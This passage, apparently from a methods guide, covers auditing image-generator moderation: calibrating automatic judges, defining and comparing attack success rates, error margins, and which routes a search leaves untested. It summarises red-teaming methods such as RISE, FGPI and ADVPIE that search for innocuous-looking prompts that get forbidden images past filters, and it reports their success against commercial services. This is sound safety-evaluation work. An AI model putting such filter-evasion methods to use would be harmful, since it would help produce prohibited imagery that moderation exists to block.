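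Some automatic judges refuse to score the worst images. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested possible judges on 582 labelled images, GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of them. An auditor who recorded each refusal as "no violation" would undercount failures. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of image generators, retains missing and invalid ratings in its records but doesn't count them as low scores.

### How well RISE's judge agreed with people

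Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. The automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each image from 0 to 1 against a detailed written criterion. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.7 as a violation.

For nudity, agreement between the human labellers (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.46 to 0.57, which is moderate. The table gives the precision and recall of Gemini and of four judges that earlier studies had used, each at the threshold from the earlier work:

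| Generator (violations / images) | Gemini | CLIP-NSFW | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro 1 (26 / 164) | 51% / 73% | 23% / 27% | 19% / 88% | 60% / 12% | 16% / 81% |
| DALL·E 3 (53 / 189) | 67% / 70% | 25% / 11% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 8% | 27% / 57% |
| GPT-Image-2 (21 / 64) | 68% / 71% | 63% / 57% | 33% / 95% | 71% / 24% | 80% / 19% |
| Nano Banana 2 (22 / 87) | 56% / 91% | 28% / 77% | 29% / 95% | 17% / 5% | 22% / 9% |

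InternVL2 found most of the violations, but at least 65% of the images it flagged were false alarms. NudeNet missed between 76% and 95% of the violations, which doesn't match the recall of 4 to 8% given in the paper's introduction. Gemini had the best balance between missed violations and false alarms on every generator, yet people judged between a third and a half of the images it flagged to be false alarms.

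Some of these differences rest on very few images. On GPT-Image-2, Gemini caught 15 of the 21 violations and CLIP-NSFW caught 12. The 95% interval for Gemini's recall is about 50 to 86%, so it is unclear which of the two judges has higher recall. The finding that NudeNet has low recall is much more certain because it holds on all four generators.

The threshold matters as much as the choice of judge. On the 582 images, which included 216 explicit violations, Gemini had 70% precision and 84% recall at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, precision rose to 95% but recall fell to 39%. The lower threshold suits a search with human review at the end, since reviewers can remove false alarms but never see the violations the judge misses.

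The other categories were harder to judge. Agreement between labellers was 0.24 for hate, 0.34 for suicide, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.38 for self-injury. On 433 DALL·E 3 images in these categories, Gemini's overall precision was 49% and its recall 69%. For suicide, it found only 37% of the violations. Because the labellers disagreed so much, some of Gemini's apparent errors are probably due to unclear labels. The labellers had no detailed rubric or examples, while Gemini had a long criterion, so better instructions might have improved both the labellers' agreement and Gemini's measured accuracy.

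### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate, or ASR, can be a share of images, of prompts or of whole attempts with many prompts. Suppose each image from a prompt has a 5% chance of being a violation. If the auditor makes three images and counts the prompt as a success when any of them is a violation, the success rate is

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14.3%

With 30 images per prompt it would be 78.5%. The system is equally safe in all three cases.

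The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. If half the prompts had a 10% chance per image and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but the rate over 30 images would be 47.9% instead of 78.5%. If an auditor publishes only the average, readers can't convert one kind of rate into another. Publishing the number of violations for each prompt solves this.

Published studies of DALL·E 3 have used very different definitions:

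| Study | What counts as a success | Images | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | At least one of five detectors flags an image | Five per prompt, with up to three rounds of rewriting | 140 attempts in seven categories | 85.71% |
| Cao and colleagues | NudeNet detects nudity | 30 for each of ten original prompts | Apparently 300 images | 31.33% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | A person confirms an explicit violation that Gemini flagged | Three per prompt | About 500 prompts | 13.33% |

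*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FGPI, a method for finding prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe pictures. Accepting an alarm from any of several detectors is reasonable for that purpose, because a developer may prefer to inspect too many pictures rather than too few. On DALL·E 3, 79 of 140 attempts succeeded with the first prompt, and 120 succeeded after up to three rounds of rewriting.

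However, false alarms accumulate under this definition. If each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures, and the errors were independent, a set of five harmless pictures would have a 72% chance of triggering at least one of the five detectors. Real detectors make overlapping errors, so the true figure would be lower but could still be large.

Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced RPG-RT in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*. Their 31.33% success rate matches 94 of 300 images, a stricter measure than the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 30 tries. They measured the comparison methods the same way, and none exceeded 5% on DALL·E 3. The weakness is that all 300 images come from only ten original prompts.

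When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran RPG-RT with NudeNet guiding the search, NudeNet flagged images from 17 prompts, but the calibrated judge accepted only three images in the whole run. NudeNet thus appears to have overcounted successes, despite its low recall in the calibration table. Its precision on the labelled DALL·E 3 images was 67%, so it apparently did much worse on images from a search optimized to make it flag them. An auditor should therefore calibrate the judge on images from the search itself, and check it again if the search changes.

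### Results on commercial services

Kharlapenko and colleagues used the same definition of success for RISE's exploration phase and for its five best strategies, with three images per prompt and people checking what Gemini had flagged. These are the results for nudity:

| Service | Phase | Gemini's rate | Human-confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Exploration | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| DALL·E 3 | Best strategies | 24.44% | 13.33% |
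| Nano Banana 2 | Exploration | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best strategies | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Exploration | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best strategies | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | Exploration | 46.10% | 40.1% |

Human review cut the rates by between 13% and 56%, so Gemini's figures alone would have been misleading. The human-confirmed rates may be slightly too low, because nobody reviewed the images that Gemini passed.

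These results are strong evidence that the three main services delivered some forbidden images, but weaker evidence of how much better RISE is than earlier methods. The researchers work for White Circle, an AI security company, which has an interest in showing that its method works and that existing protections fail. They also labelled the images themselves, and their protocol doesn't mention hiding which method had made each image. But they published their judge's modest precision and reported final rates well below its raw scores, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted impressive numbers.

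Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their reproductions of earlier methods as best effort. Cao and colleagues' ten prompts weren't public, so they used 33 others. Xu and colleagues' paper gives an address for its code and data, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found nothing usable there, so they rebuilt the method from its description and tested it on an open generator. The drop from 73.3% to 6.7% therefore isn't a direct rescoring of the 85.71% that Xu and colleagues reported for DALL·E 3.

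The services may also have changed between the studies. A method that really worked on DALL·E 3 in early 2025 could have failed later because OpenAI improved its filters. Nobody can settle this by repeating the experiments, because OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to Promptfoo's guide *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E* (2024, since updated).

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

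People can't always review every flagged image. The simplest correction is to label a sample of them and multiply the raw rate by the judge's precision. For images about suicide on Nano Banana 2, Gemini's raw rate was 15.0% and its precision was 60%, so Kharlapenko and colleagues reported

15.0% × 0.60 = 9.0%

The 60% precision estimate comes from one person's labels on 30 flagged images. Its 95% interval is about 42 to 75%, so the corrected rate could be from about 6 to 11% even if the raw rate were exact. The correction also applies a precision measured per image to a rate measured per prompt. A prompt with two flagged images is more likely to have produced a real violation than a prompt with one, so the correction may lower the rate too much.

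Auditors need to measure precision separately for each category. On Nano Banana 2, the raw rates were similar for self-injury (50.5%) and graphic violence (54.9%), but correction lowered them to 47.0% and 20.9%, respectively.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations that the judge missed. A fuller correction uses recall, r, and specificity, s, which is the share of harmless images that the judge correctly passes. If θ is the true rate, the expected raw rate p is

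p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

The first part is the violations that the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval for automatic judges.

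Suppose a judge with 80% recall and 95% specificity flags 150 of 1,000 images. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. About 107 of the flagged images are real violations and 43 are false alarms, and the judge missed another 27 violations. Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision would give 10.7%, because it leaves out the missed violations.

The formula works badly with a weak judge. If recall is 20% and the raw rate is still 15%, a specificity of 95% gives an estimate of 67%, 90% gives 50% and 85% gives zero. An auditor with a small calibration sample can't tell these cases apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r + s − 1 is small, and that reusing a calibration for another model assumes the judge has the same error rates on both.

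If a judge with low recall gives a raw rate of zero, no formula can recover the true rate from it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an automatic judge of customer-service-style agents, concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate. NudeNet found 5% of the violations on Nano Banana 2, so a report of "no violations" based on NudeNet alone would be equally uninformative. The auditor would have to label some of the unflagged images by hand.

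### The margin of error

Suppose an auditor tests 500 independent prompts and finds 16 failures, a rate of 3.2%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. The result is about 2.0 to 5.1%. This is close to RISE's result with its best strategies on GPT-Image-2. The 1,500 images in that test don't make n equal to 1,500, because each success or failure belongs to a group of three images. Kharlapenko and colleagues make this point themselves and give no intervals for the commercial services.

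An adaptive search also breaks the assumption that the prompts are independent. After a success, the search tries similar prompts, which tend to succeed or fail together, so sixteen moderation failures might all come from one weakness. In RISE, even how many times each strategy is tested depends on earlier results.

A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With five strategies of 100 prompts each and a ρ of only 0.05, this divisor is 5.95, so 500 prompts carry about as much information as 84 independent ones. The interval widens from 2.0–5.1% to about 1.0–9.5%.

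When there are many groups, the auditor can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, did this 10,000 times with 82 papers as the groups. It also varied the judge's recall and specificity each time, so the interval accounted for errors in the judge's calibration. The same procedure would suit an audit with dozens of separate searches, but five strategies are too few.

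The better solution is to separate searching from measuring. The auditor finishes the search, freezes the strategies and draws a fixed number of new prompts from each. This gives a failure rate for those strategies that is unaffected by steering towards recent successes. The auditor has to rerun the search from the start to find out how much the search itself varies. The three RISE runs that averaged 4.75% on an open generator had a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. None of these intervals covers kinds of failure that the search never found, which need a separate estimate.

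### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kind of attack goals, the same definition of success and the same way of combining repeated attempts. The measurements must also be valid, meaning that the prompts and the judge reflect those definitions.

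Their main example of the first condition comes from language models. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one called GCG. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each request and counted as a success if the best-scoring one was harmful, while GCG had one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that repeating each unmodified request 50 times succeeded for 83% of requests on one version of Llama 2. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. An auditor who reports success over many tries should therefore include plain repetition as a baseline.

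The second condition can fail even if two studies use the same judge. Suppose two systems each produce violations half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's output. If it catches 90% of the first system's violations but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless output, the measured violation rate will be 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless output, the measured rate will be 46%. The first system will look much worse, though the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

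Prompts can also be invalid. In one set of supposedly harmful requests, ten about political activities were reviewed, and only one was judged to be a request that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

By these standards, RISE's 3.27% for GPT-Image-2 can't be compared with OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0, its product from the same generation. OpenAI found that 1.64% of hostile prompts overall, and 2.07% of sexual ones, led to an unsafe image. OpenAI fixed its prompts in advance and used automatic labels, while RISE adapted its prompts to the service, made three images for each and used human labels, so the two sets of results could both be accurate.

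Comparisons within OpenAI's own test are much sounder because each system received the same prompts, but the counts are small. Unsafe sexual images fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which is consistent with a drop from four prompts to one out of 193. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts whose outcome changed. If three had changed from unsafe to safe and none the other way, the p-value would be 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe images were significant at that level.

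Some audits don't need a comparable rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues note, red-teaming can be used just to prove that a failure exists, and one confirmed image is enough for that.

### Reporting severity, effort and over-blocking

A success rate gives a barely visible bicycle the same weight as one that fills the picture. The auditor can add a severity scale, but has to define what it measures. The five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, rates how fully a language model complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. For pictures, a scale might measure how explicit the content is, how realistic it looks or how much it could hurt a real person. A picture can score high on one of these and low on another, so it is better to score them separately.

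Severity scores need their own calibration. *FVH-Bench* compares the average score from three AI models with the average from human raters. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' ranking of the images matches the human ranking, and the mean absolute error measures how far apart the scores are. Both are necessary because a model can rank images correctly and still score them too high. If people score four images 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rankings match but every score is one point too high. A developer who treats 4 as urgent would then prioritize a failure that people had rated 3.

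Effort per failure is the total number of requests divided by the number of confirmed failures. The total should include requests from the exploration phase and from runs that found nothing, since an attacker would have to make those too. An auditor who had white-box access or a head start from earlier work should say so, because the figure would otherwise overstate how easily an outsider could find failures.

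Measuring over-blocking requires a separate set of requests that the policy allows. The search prompts are unsuitable because they were optimised to cause violations. In the bicycle audit, the set might include motorcycles, unicycles, cycling helmets and round spectacles, along with ordinary requests unrelated to wheels. OpenAI (2025) measured both needless refusals and unsafe output in GPT-4o's image generation, using automated tests built from thousands of human red-teaming conversations.

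The results of an imaginary bicycle audit might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 16 of 500 prompts (3.2%), with three images per prompt and every flagged image checked by people |
| Margin of error | 1.0–9.5%, allowing for similar results within each of the five strategies |
| Severity of the worst image per prompt | Bicycle as the main subject in 3, clear in the background in 5, borderline in 8 |
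| Effort | 4,000 requests including exploration, or 250 per failure |
| Over-blocking | 18 of 300 allowed requests blocked (6%) |
| Judge | 65% precision and 80% recall on separately labelled images from the same search |

A reader who thinks borderline cases shouldn't count can calculate a stricter rate of 8 in 500, or 1.6%. Readers who care mainly about customers may worry more about the 6% of allowed requests that the service refused.

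## What a search leaves untested

One confirmed image proves that a moderation system has a gap, but a search that finds nothing shows only that this method, with this budget, didn't find one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs" (quoted in Lee and Böhme, 2025, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*).

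An unsuccessful search can still be useful evidence, but how useful it is depends on which inputs the search could reach. Any one search leaves out most of what users can do with a generator.

### The set of unsafe prompts

Li and colleagues, who developed DREAM, define what a perfect search would find. Let V be the system's vocabulary, T the maximum length of a prompt and X = Vᵀ the set of all possible prompts. The set of unsafe prompts is

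A = {x ∈ X | O(G(x)) = 1}

where G(x) is what the system returns for prompt x, and O is a perfect judge that gives 1 for an unsafe image and 0 for a safe image or a blocked request.

Nobody has a perfect judge, because people disagree about which images are unsafe. In practice, researchers use a score S and a threshold τ, which define a substitute set:

A_τ = {x ∈ X | S(G(x)) ≥ τ}

An auditor can easily check whether one prompt belongs to this set, but to be sure of finding every member, they would have to try every prompt. The number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a limit of ten words, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

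Even that wouldn't be enough for a real generator. The definition assumes that G gives one fixed result per prompt, but most systems start from new random noise each time, so a prompt that fails once in 200 attempts would probably pass a single test. The definition also covers only text prompts, although many services also accept images.

Li and colleagues argue that auditors often don't need the whole set, because training a model to resist a moderate number of varied unsafe prompts can protect it against many similar ones. They therefore aim for a smaller set that is diverse and representative. This is a sensible goal for repairing a model, but nobody can check whether a sample is representative without being able to list the whole set. For example, if all the known failures are photographs of bicycles, fixing them may not fix failures involving drawings of bicycles.

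### How the starting prompts limit a search

Many searches start from prompts that people wrote. If the search changes one word at a time, it tests only prompts close to each starting prompt and can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that scores higher than every small variation on it. For example, a prompt about a wheel leaning against a wall might score 0.6, and changing any one word might lower the score. The search would then miss a completely different prompt, about a courier at work, that would score 0.9.

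Kharlapenko and colleagues measured this dependence in RPG-RT, which trains a language model to rewrite starting prompts, or seeds. They compared the prompts from each seed by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. The mean for RPG-RT was 0.81. For their own method, RISE, it was 0.54 or 0.64, depending on how they grouped the prompts. RPG-RT's wording was also less varied, with 5.8 two-word sequences per attempt compared with 17.9 to 22.9 for RISE. Both methods had used about 5,000 calls.

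The groups weren't identical, since RPG-RT had 33 seeds and one of the RISE figures covers only its ten best combinations of scene and strategy. In a more convincing test, the researchers gave RPG-RT simpler seeds, some more explicit than the originals and some less, and it had no successes under their calibrated judge. Its earlier successes therefore seem to be due mostly to whoever wrote the original seeds. Auditors who use such a method should repeat it with seeds from several people who haven't seen each other's work.

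DREAM's penalty for prompts that resemble each other uses a similar measure:

E_div = average of cos(e(x), e(x′)) over pairs of different prompts

where e(x) is the embedding of prompt x. Li and colleagues added it because the trained model otherwise covered too few meanings. They suspect that a few keywords and their close variants account for most unsafe prompts, so a search that samples the likeliest ones will rarely visit the others.

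A low average similarity shows that the prompts are varied, but they may still expose the same failure. For example, prompts about a courier in Rome and a birthday party in Osaka might both succeed because the filter misses small bicycles in the background. The auditor should therefore also sort the confirmed failures by apparent cause, such as small, drawn or partly hidden bicycles, and report how many causes the search found.

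### Why one setting can't stand for another

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested what happens when only the filter's threshold changes. On their stand-in system, the filter blocks images that score above the threshold, so 0.05 is much stricter than 0.85. They trained two attackers with their calibrated judge and measured the share of images that it counted as violations:

| Attacker | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
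|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI-style search | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter threshold stopped the attacks these two attackers had learned, so an auditor who used only them at that setting would have reported no failures. But in one run on the strictly filtered generator, RISE succeeded with 2.87% of its prompts, according to the same automatic judge.

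Kharlapenko and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-Image models through an interface with two moderation levels, a strict default called "auto" and a much more permissive one called "low". They used the default for their main results. A company that builds a product with the permissive level can't rely on an audit of the default, because images that the default would block may reach its customers.

An audit in one configuration is evidence about that configuration only. As a quick first check of another setting, the auditor can resend the prompts that succeeded, and any that still work are failures there too. If none work, the auditor needs to run a new search at that setting, preferably with a method that has already succeeded against similarly strict filters.

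### Harms and languages outside the search

A search can't be expected to find harms that its criterion leaves out. Filters can have the same gap. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, for example, had no concept for violence. An auditor who takes every criterion from the company's policy may repeat the policy's omissions. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies of three large image platforms and found broad coverage of hate, violence and sexual content, but weaker coverage of self-harm and political content.

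Results for one harm are a poor guide to others. Yang and colleagues tested how image-editing systems treated unsafe pictures in 11 categories. OpenAI's system allowed 14.8% of requests involving sexual pictures but 70.4% of those involving political ones. Google's Gemini allowed only 34.8% of the political requests. An audit limited to sexual content would have missed most of this difference between the two systems.

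An image generator can appear safe in a language because it doesn't understand the prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese and generated ten images from each with seven models. Two diffusion models had an unsafe score of zero on every prompt, but they had produced damaged or unrelated pictures because they couldn't interpret Chinese. The other five, built on multilingual language models, were more likely to produce unsafe images. Before treating a zero as evidence of safety, an auditor should request something harmless in the same language, such as a teapot, and check that it appears.

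People also mix languages within a sentence. *Going PLACES* (2026) compared how two text classifiers, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, treated such prompts and their English versions. One classifier passed as safe about 25% of the mixed-language prompts whose English versions it had flagged, so an English-only audit can overestimate how well a prompt filter works. The test covered only the text classifiers and doesn't show how many of these prompts would have led to a forbidden image.

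### Editing, combining and repeated requests

Many generators can also edit an uploaded picture, combine several pictures or revise a result over several turns. A text-only search tests none of these functions.

Yang and colleagues built an image-editing benchmark by pairing each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the picture's quality; three asked the system to hide or anonymise sensitive content; and three had a harmful purpose. Because every picture had the same instructions, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures.

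Gemini refused 87.1% of requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's system refused 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. With harmful instructions, the picture changed the share of allowed requests by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for OpenAI's system. Moderation apparently depended much more on the text than on the picture.

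These figures count decisions to allow or refuse a request, and nobody judged the edited pictures. Some of the allowed edits may have been harmless, so they are only possible moderation failures. Even so, the gap is large enough that an audit based on text prompts can't replace an audit of editing.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, compared more routes. They wrote descriptions of 781 unsafe pictures and adapted them into requests that used text alone, edited one picture, combined two pictures or worked through several turns. In the routes that involved pictures, they tried to make each part look harmless by itself. Three AI models judged the results, and their average scores closely followed those of human raters on a sample. These were the failure rates for four of the systems:

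| System | Text prompt | Editing | Combining pictures | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not supported | 53.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

GPT-5's moderation did worse on every other route than on text alone. Gemini's did worse on editing and repeated requests, and about the same on combining pictures. The two open models, Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, did worst on plain text, perhaps partly because they were less able to carry out complicated requests. No single route was worst for every model, so an auditor cannot test one route in place of the rest.

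Results can also become outdated when a new version of a model fails more often than the old one. Lee and colleagues compared the open model Show-o with its successor, Show-o2, and found that the failure rate on text prompts rose from 60.6% to 65.8% for generated images and from 15.5% to 54.1% for written answers. They suspect the change of underlying language model was partly responsible. A developer who replaces one component may therefore need to repeat tests that the old version passed.

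### Failures that start from harmless requests

Many audits start with a request the system should refuse and then look for a version that gets through. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* instead starts with harmless requests and looks for implicit vulnerabilities, which are prompts that seem acceptable but lead to harmful pictures.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 30 safe starting prompts for each of 11 categories of harm. Their method, ADVPIE, revised each prompt over 20 rounds and made three images per round. In the tests on open models, an attempt succeeded only if OpenAI's moderation classifier considered the prompt safe and an automatic judge considered at least one of the three images harmful. The paper reports results from three such judges. Three people also assessed 220 pairs of prompts and images for each model, and counted a success if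 the prompt looked harmless and the image didn't:

| Generator | Gemma | LLaVA Guard | Google SafeSearch | Majority of human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.45% | 24.73% | 0.11% | 11.5% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.52% | 23.61% | 0.59% | 15.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.71% | 49.64% | 1.21% | 11.0% |

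The success rates from the human raters are the best guide here. Gemma also guided the search, so the search could exploit Gemma's mistakes, and SafeSearch covers a much narrower range of harms. The raters often disagreed, though. At least one saw a success in 33.5 to 37.0% of the pairs, but all three saw one in only 1.5 to 3.0%.

The two generators with safety training did far better than the two without it when rated by Gemma and LLaVA Guard, but the human majority rates show no such advantage. With 220 pairs per generator, the small differences between the human rates could easily be chance, so they can't be used to rank the models.

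The study starts its search from harmless prompts rather than openly forbidden requests, which mainly test whether someone can disguise a bad intention. Searching this way can reveal pictures that a prompt filter has little chance of stopping, because the text contains nothing obviously wrong. Some of these failures might also affect people who never wanted a forbidden picture.

The results don't show how often ordinary requests produce harmful images by accident. The search steered its prompts towards harm, and "safe" meant only that a text classifier had let the prompt through. At least one of the paper's printed examples openly asks for gore. To estimate the risk of accidental failures, an auditor would have to test ordinary requests without steering them.

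### Estimating what remains

Suppose an auditor draws 300 prompts independently from a fixed collection, makes one image from each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for prompts from this collection is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of trials. For a service that generates a billion images, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10 million failures.

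If a test does find failures, the auditor can also estimate how much of their variety it missed. Suppose there are 60 failures, sorted by apparent cause, and 5 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

f₁ / n = 5 / 60 ≈ 8%

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of failures. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma codes.

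If the auditor sets aside one of the 60 failures at random, there is a 5 in 60 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 59. The next failure should have roughly the same chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the first 60.

The 8% is the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If 3% of prompts fail, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is only about 0.25%. The estimate doesn't give the number of missing types, which could be one fairly common type or hundreds of rare ones. It also depends on how the auditor sorts the failures. Splitting "small bicycles" into ten kinds of street scene would probably create more types that appear once, while putting all 60 failures into one type would reduce the estimate to zero.

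Sixty failures is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent samples, based on work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With 60 failures and 95% confidence, the maximum error is 67 percentage points, so the true value is only guaranteed to lie between 0 and 75%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of types. But guaranteeing an error below 10 points would take about 2,600 failures.

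A type that appeared once may also need more testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea from situations a test never included to those it included too rarely for a reliable result. An auditor could set a similar minimum, such as 50 tests for each language, and count anything below it as a gap.

### Why the estimates fail for an adaptive search

Both estimates assume that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution, which isn't true of an adaptive search.

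Suppose a search gets stuck and sends 300 slight variations of one prompt about a wheel. If none produces a bicycle, the formula still gives a bound of 1%, even though the search has tested little more than one idea.

The Good–Turing estimate can go wrong just as badly. When a search finds a new type of failure, it tries similar prompts, so a type that appeared once soon appears ten times. The number of types seen only once, and with it the estimate, may then fall to zero even if large parts of the system remain unexplored. The search may also improve with experience, which makes new discoveries more likely than its early results suggest.

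Software researchers have studied the same problem in fuzzing, which tests programs with many automatically generated inputs. Greybox fuzzing tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, then saves and varies the inputs that reach new parts. *STADS* (2018) compares discovering new program behaviour to discovering species, so that testers can use ecologists' methods for estimating how much remains unseen. It found that adaptive bias, the distortion caused by adapting the search to earlier discoveries, is largest at the start and shrinks as discoveries slow down.

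Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that risk estimates designed for independent tests were substantially too low for greybox fuzzing, making programs look safer than they were. A tester who trusted these estimates might stop with orders of magnitude more testing still needed to reach the desired level of risk.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. The "reset" estimate uses only results since the fuzzer last saved a new input, because its behaviour stays the same between those changes. The "mean local" estimate makes a separate calculation for each saved input, then averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each one. Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs and added an improved version of the second:

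| Estimate | Typical error in the chance of a new discovery |
|---|---|
| Reset | Too low by a factor of about 2,600 |
| Mean local | Too high by a factor of about 70 |
| Mean local, improved | Too high by a factor of about 33 |

Lee and Böhme's improvement counts a program run once, however many new pieces of code it reaches. The ordinary formula counts each piece separately, so a run that reaches 1,000 new pieces can even give a "probability" above 1. An image auditor should likewise count a picture once when it reveals several new types of failure.

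Overestimating the remaining risk is safer than underestimating it, since it leads to extra testing. But a 33-fold overestimate would turn a true chance of 0.1% into 3.3%, which is too inaccurate for deciding when to stop testing. Fuzzers can also run thousands of tests a second, while an audit of a hosted generator may have a few thousand images in total.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to another correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use when they search more heavily near earlier finds. It gives less weight to observations that the search was more likely to make. If a search was ten times as likely to test one prompt as another, the first would count a tenth as much. This works only if the auditor can calculate those probabilities, which is difficult when a language model keeps rewriting its own instructions.

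Another idea is to wait until the number of types seen once equals the number seen twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) planned to test whether adaptive bias is small enough at that point. They would compare ordinary greybox fuzzing with runs that ignore feedback, and use artificial programs for which they know the right answer. The paper doesn't report results, so it doesn't give auditors grounds to adopt the rule.

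For now, an auditor has two simpler options. The first is to test new prompts drawn after the search has ended, as when estimating a failure rate. With a trained prompt writer such as DREAM's, both estimates would then apply, though only to prompts from that writer. The second is to count each search as one trial. If 20 independent searches from randomly chosen starting prompts all find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that another search of the same kind would succeed less than 14% of the time. This conclusion is justified, but weak for a test that uses perhaps 50,000 images.

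The rate of new discoveries can help auditors decide when to stop a search. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of ending a run when it covers fewer than ten new branches of a program in 15 minutes. ADVPIE's success rate on one model kept rising until about 250 rounds, so its main tests, which ran for 20 rounds, ended well before the method reached its limit. Even if the success rate had levelled off, that would show only that this method had stopped improving.

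No correction can account for failures on a route the search never used. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. Likewise, results from text prompts contain no information about failures that require an uploaded picture.

### Showing the gaps in a coverage table

A coverage table shows which combinations an audit tested and which it left out. This one is for an imaginary service whose policy bans bicycles, umbrellas and kites. Each result gives the number of failures and the number of requests, all in English and on one version of the system:

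| Category | Setting | Text prompt | Editing a picture | Combining pictures | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
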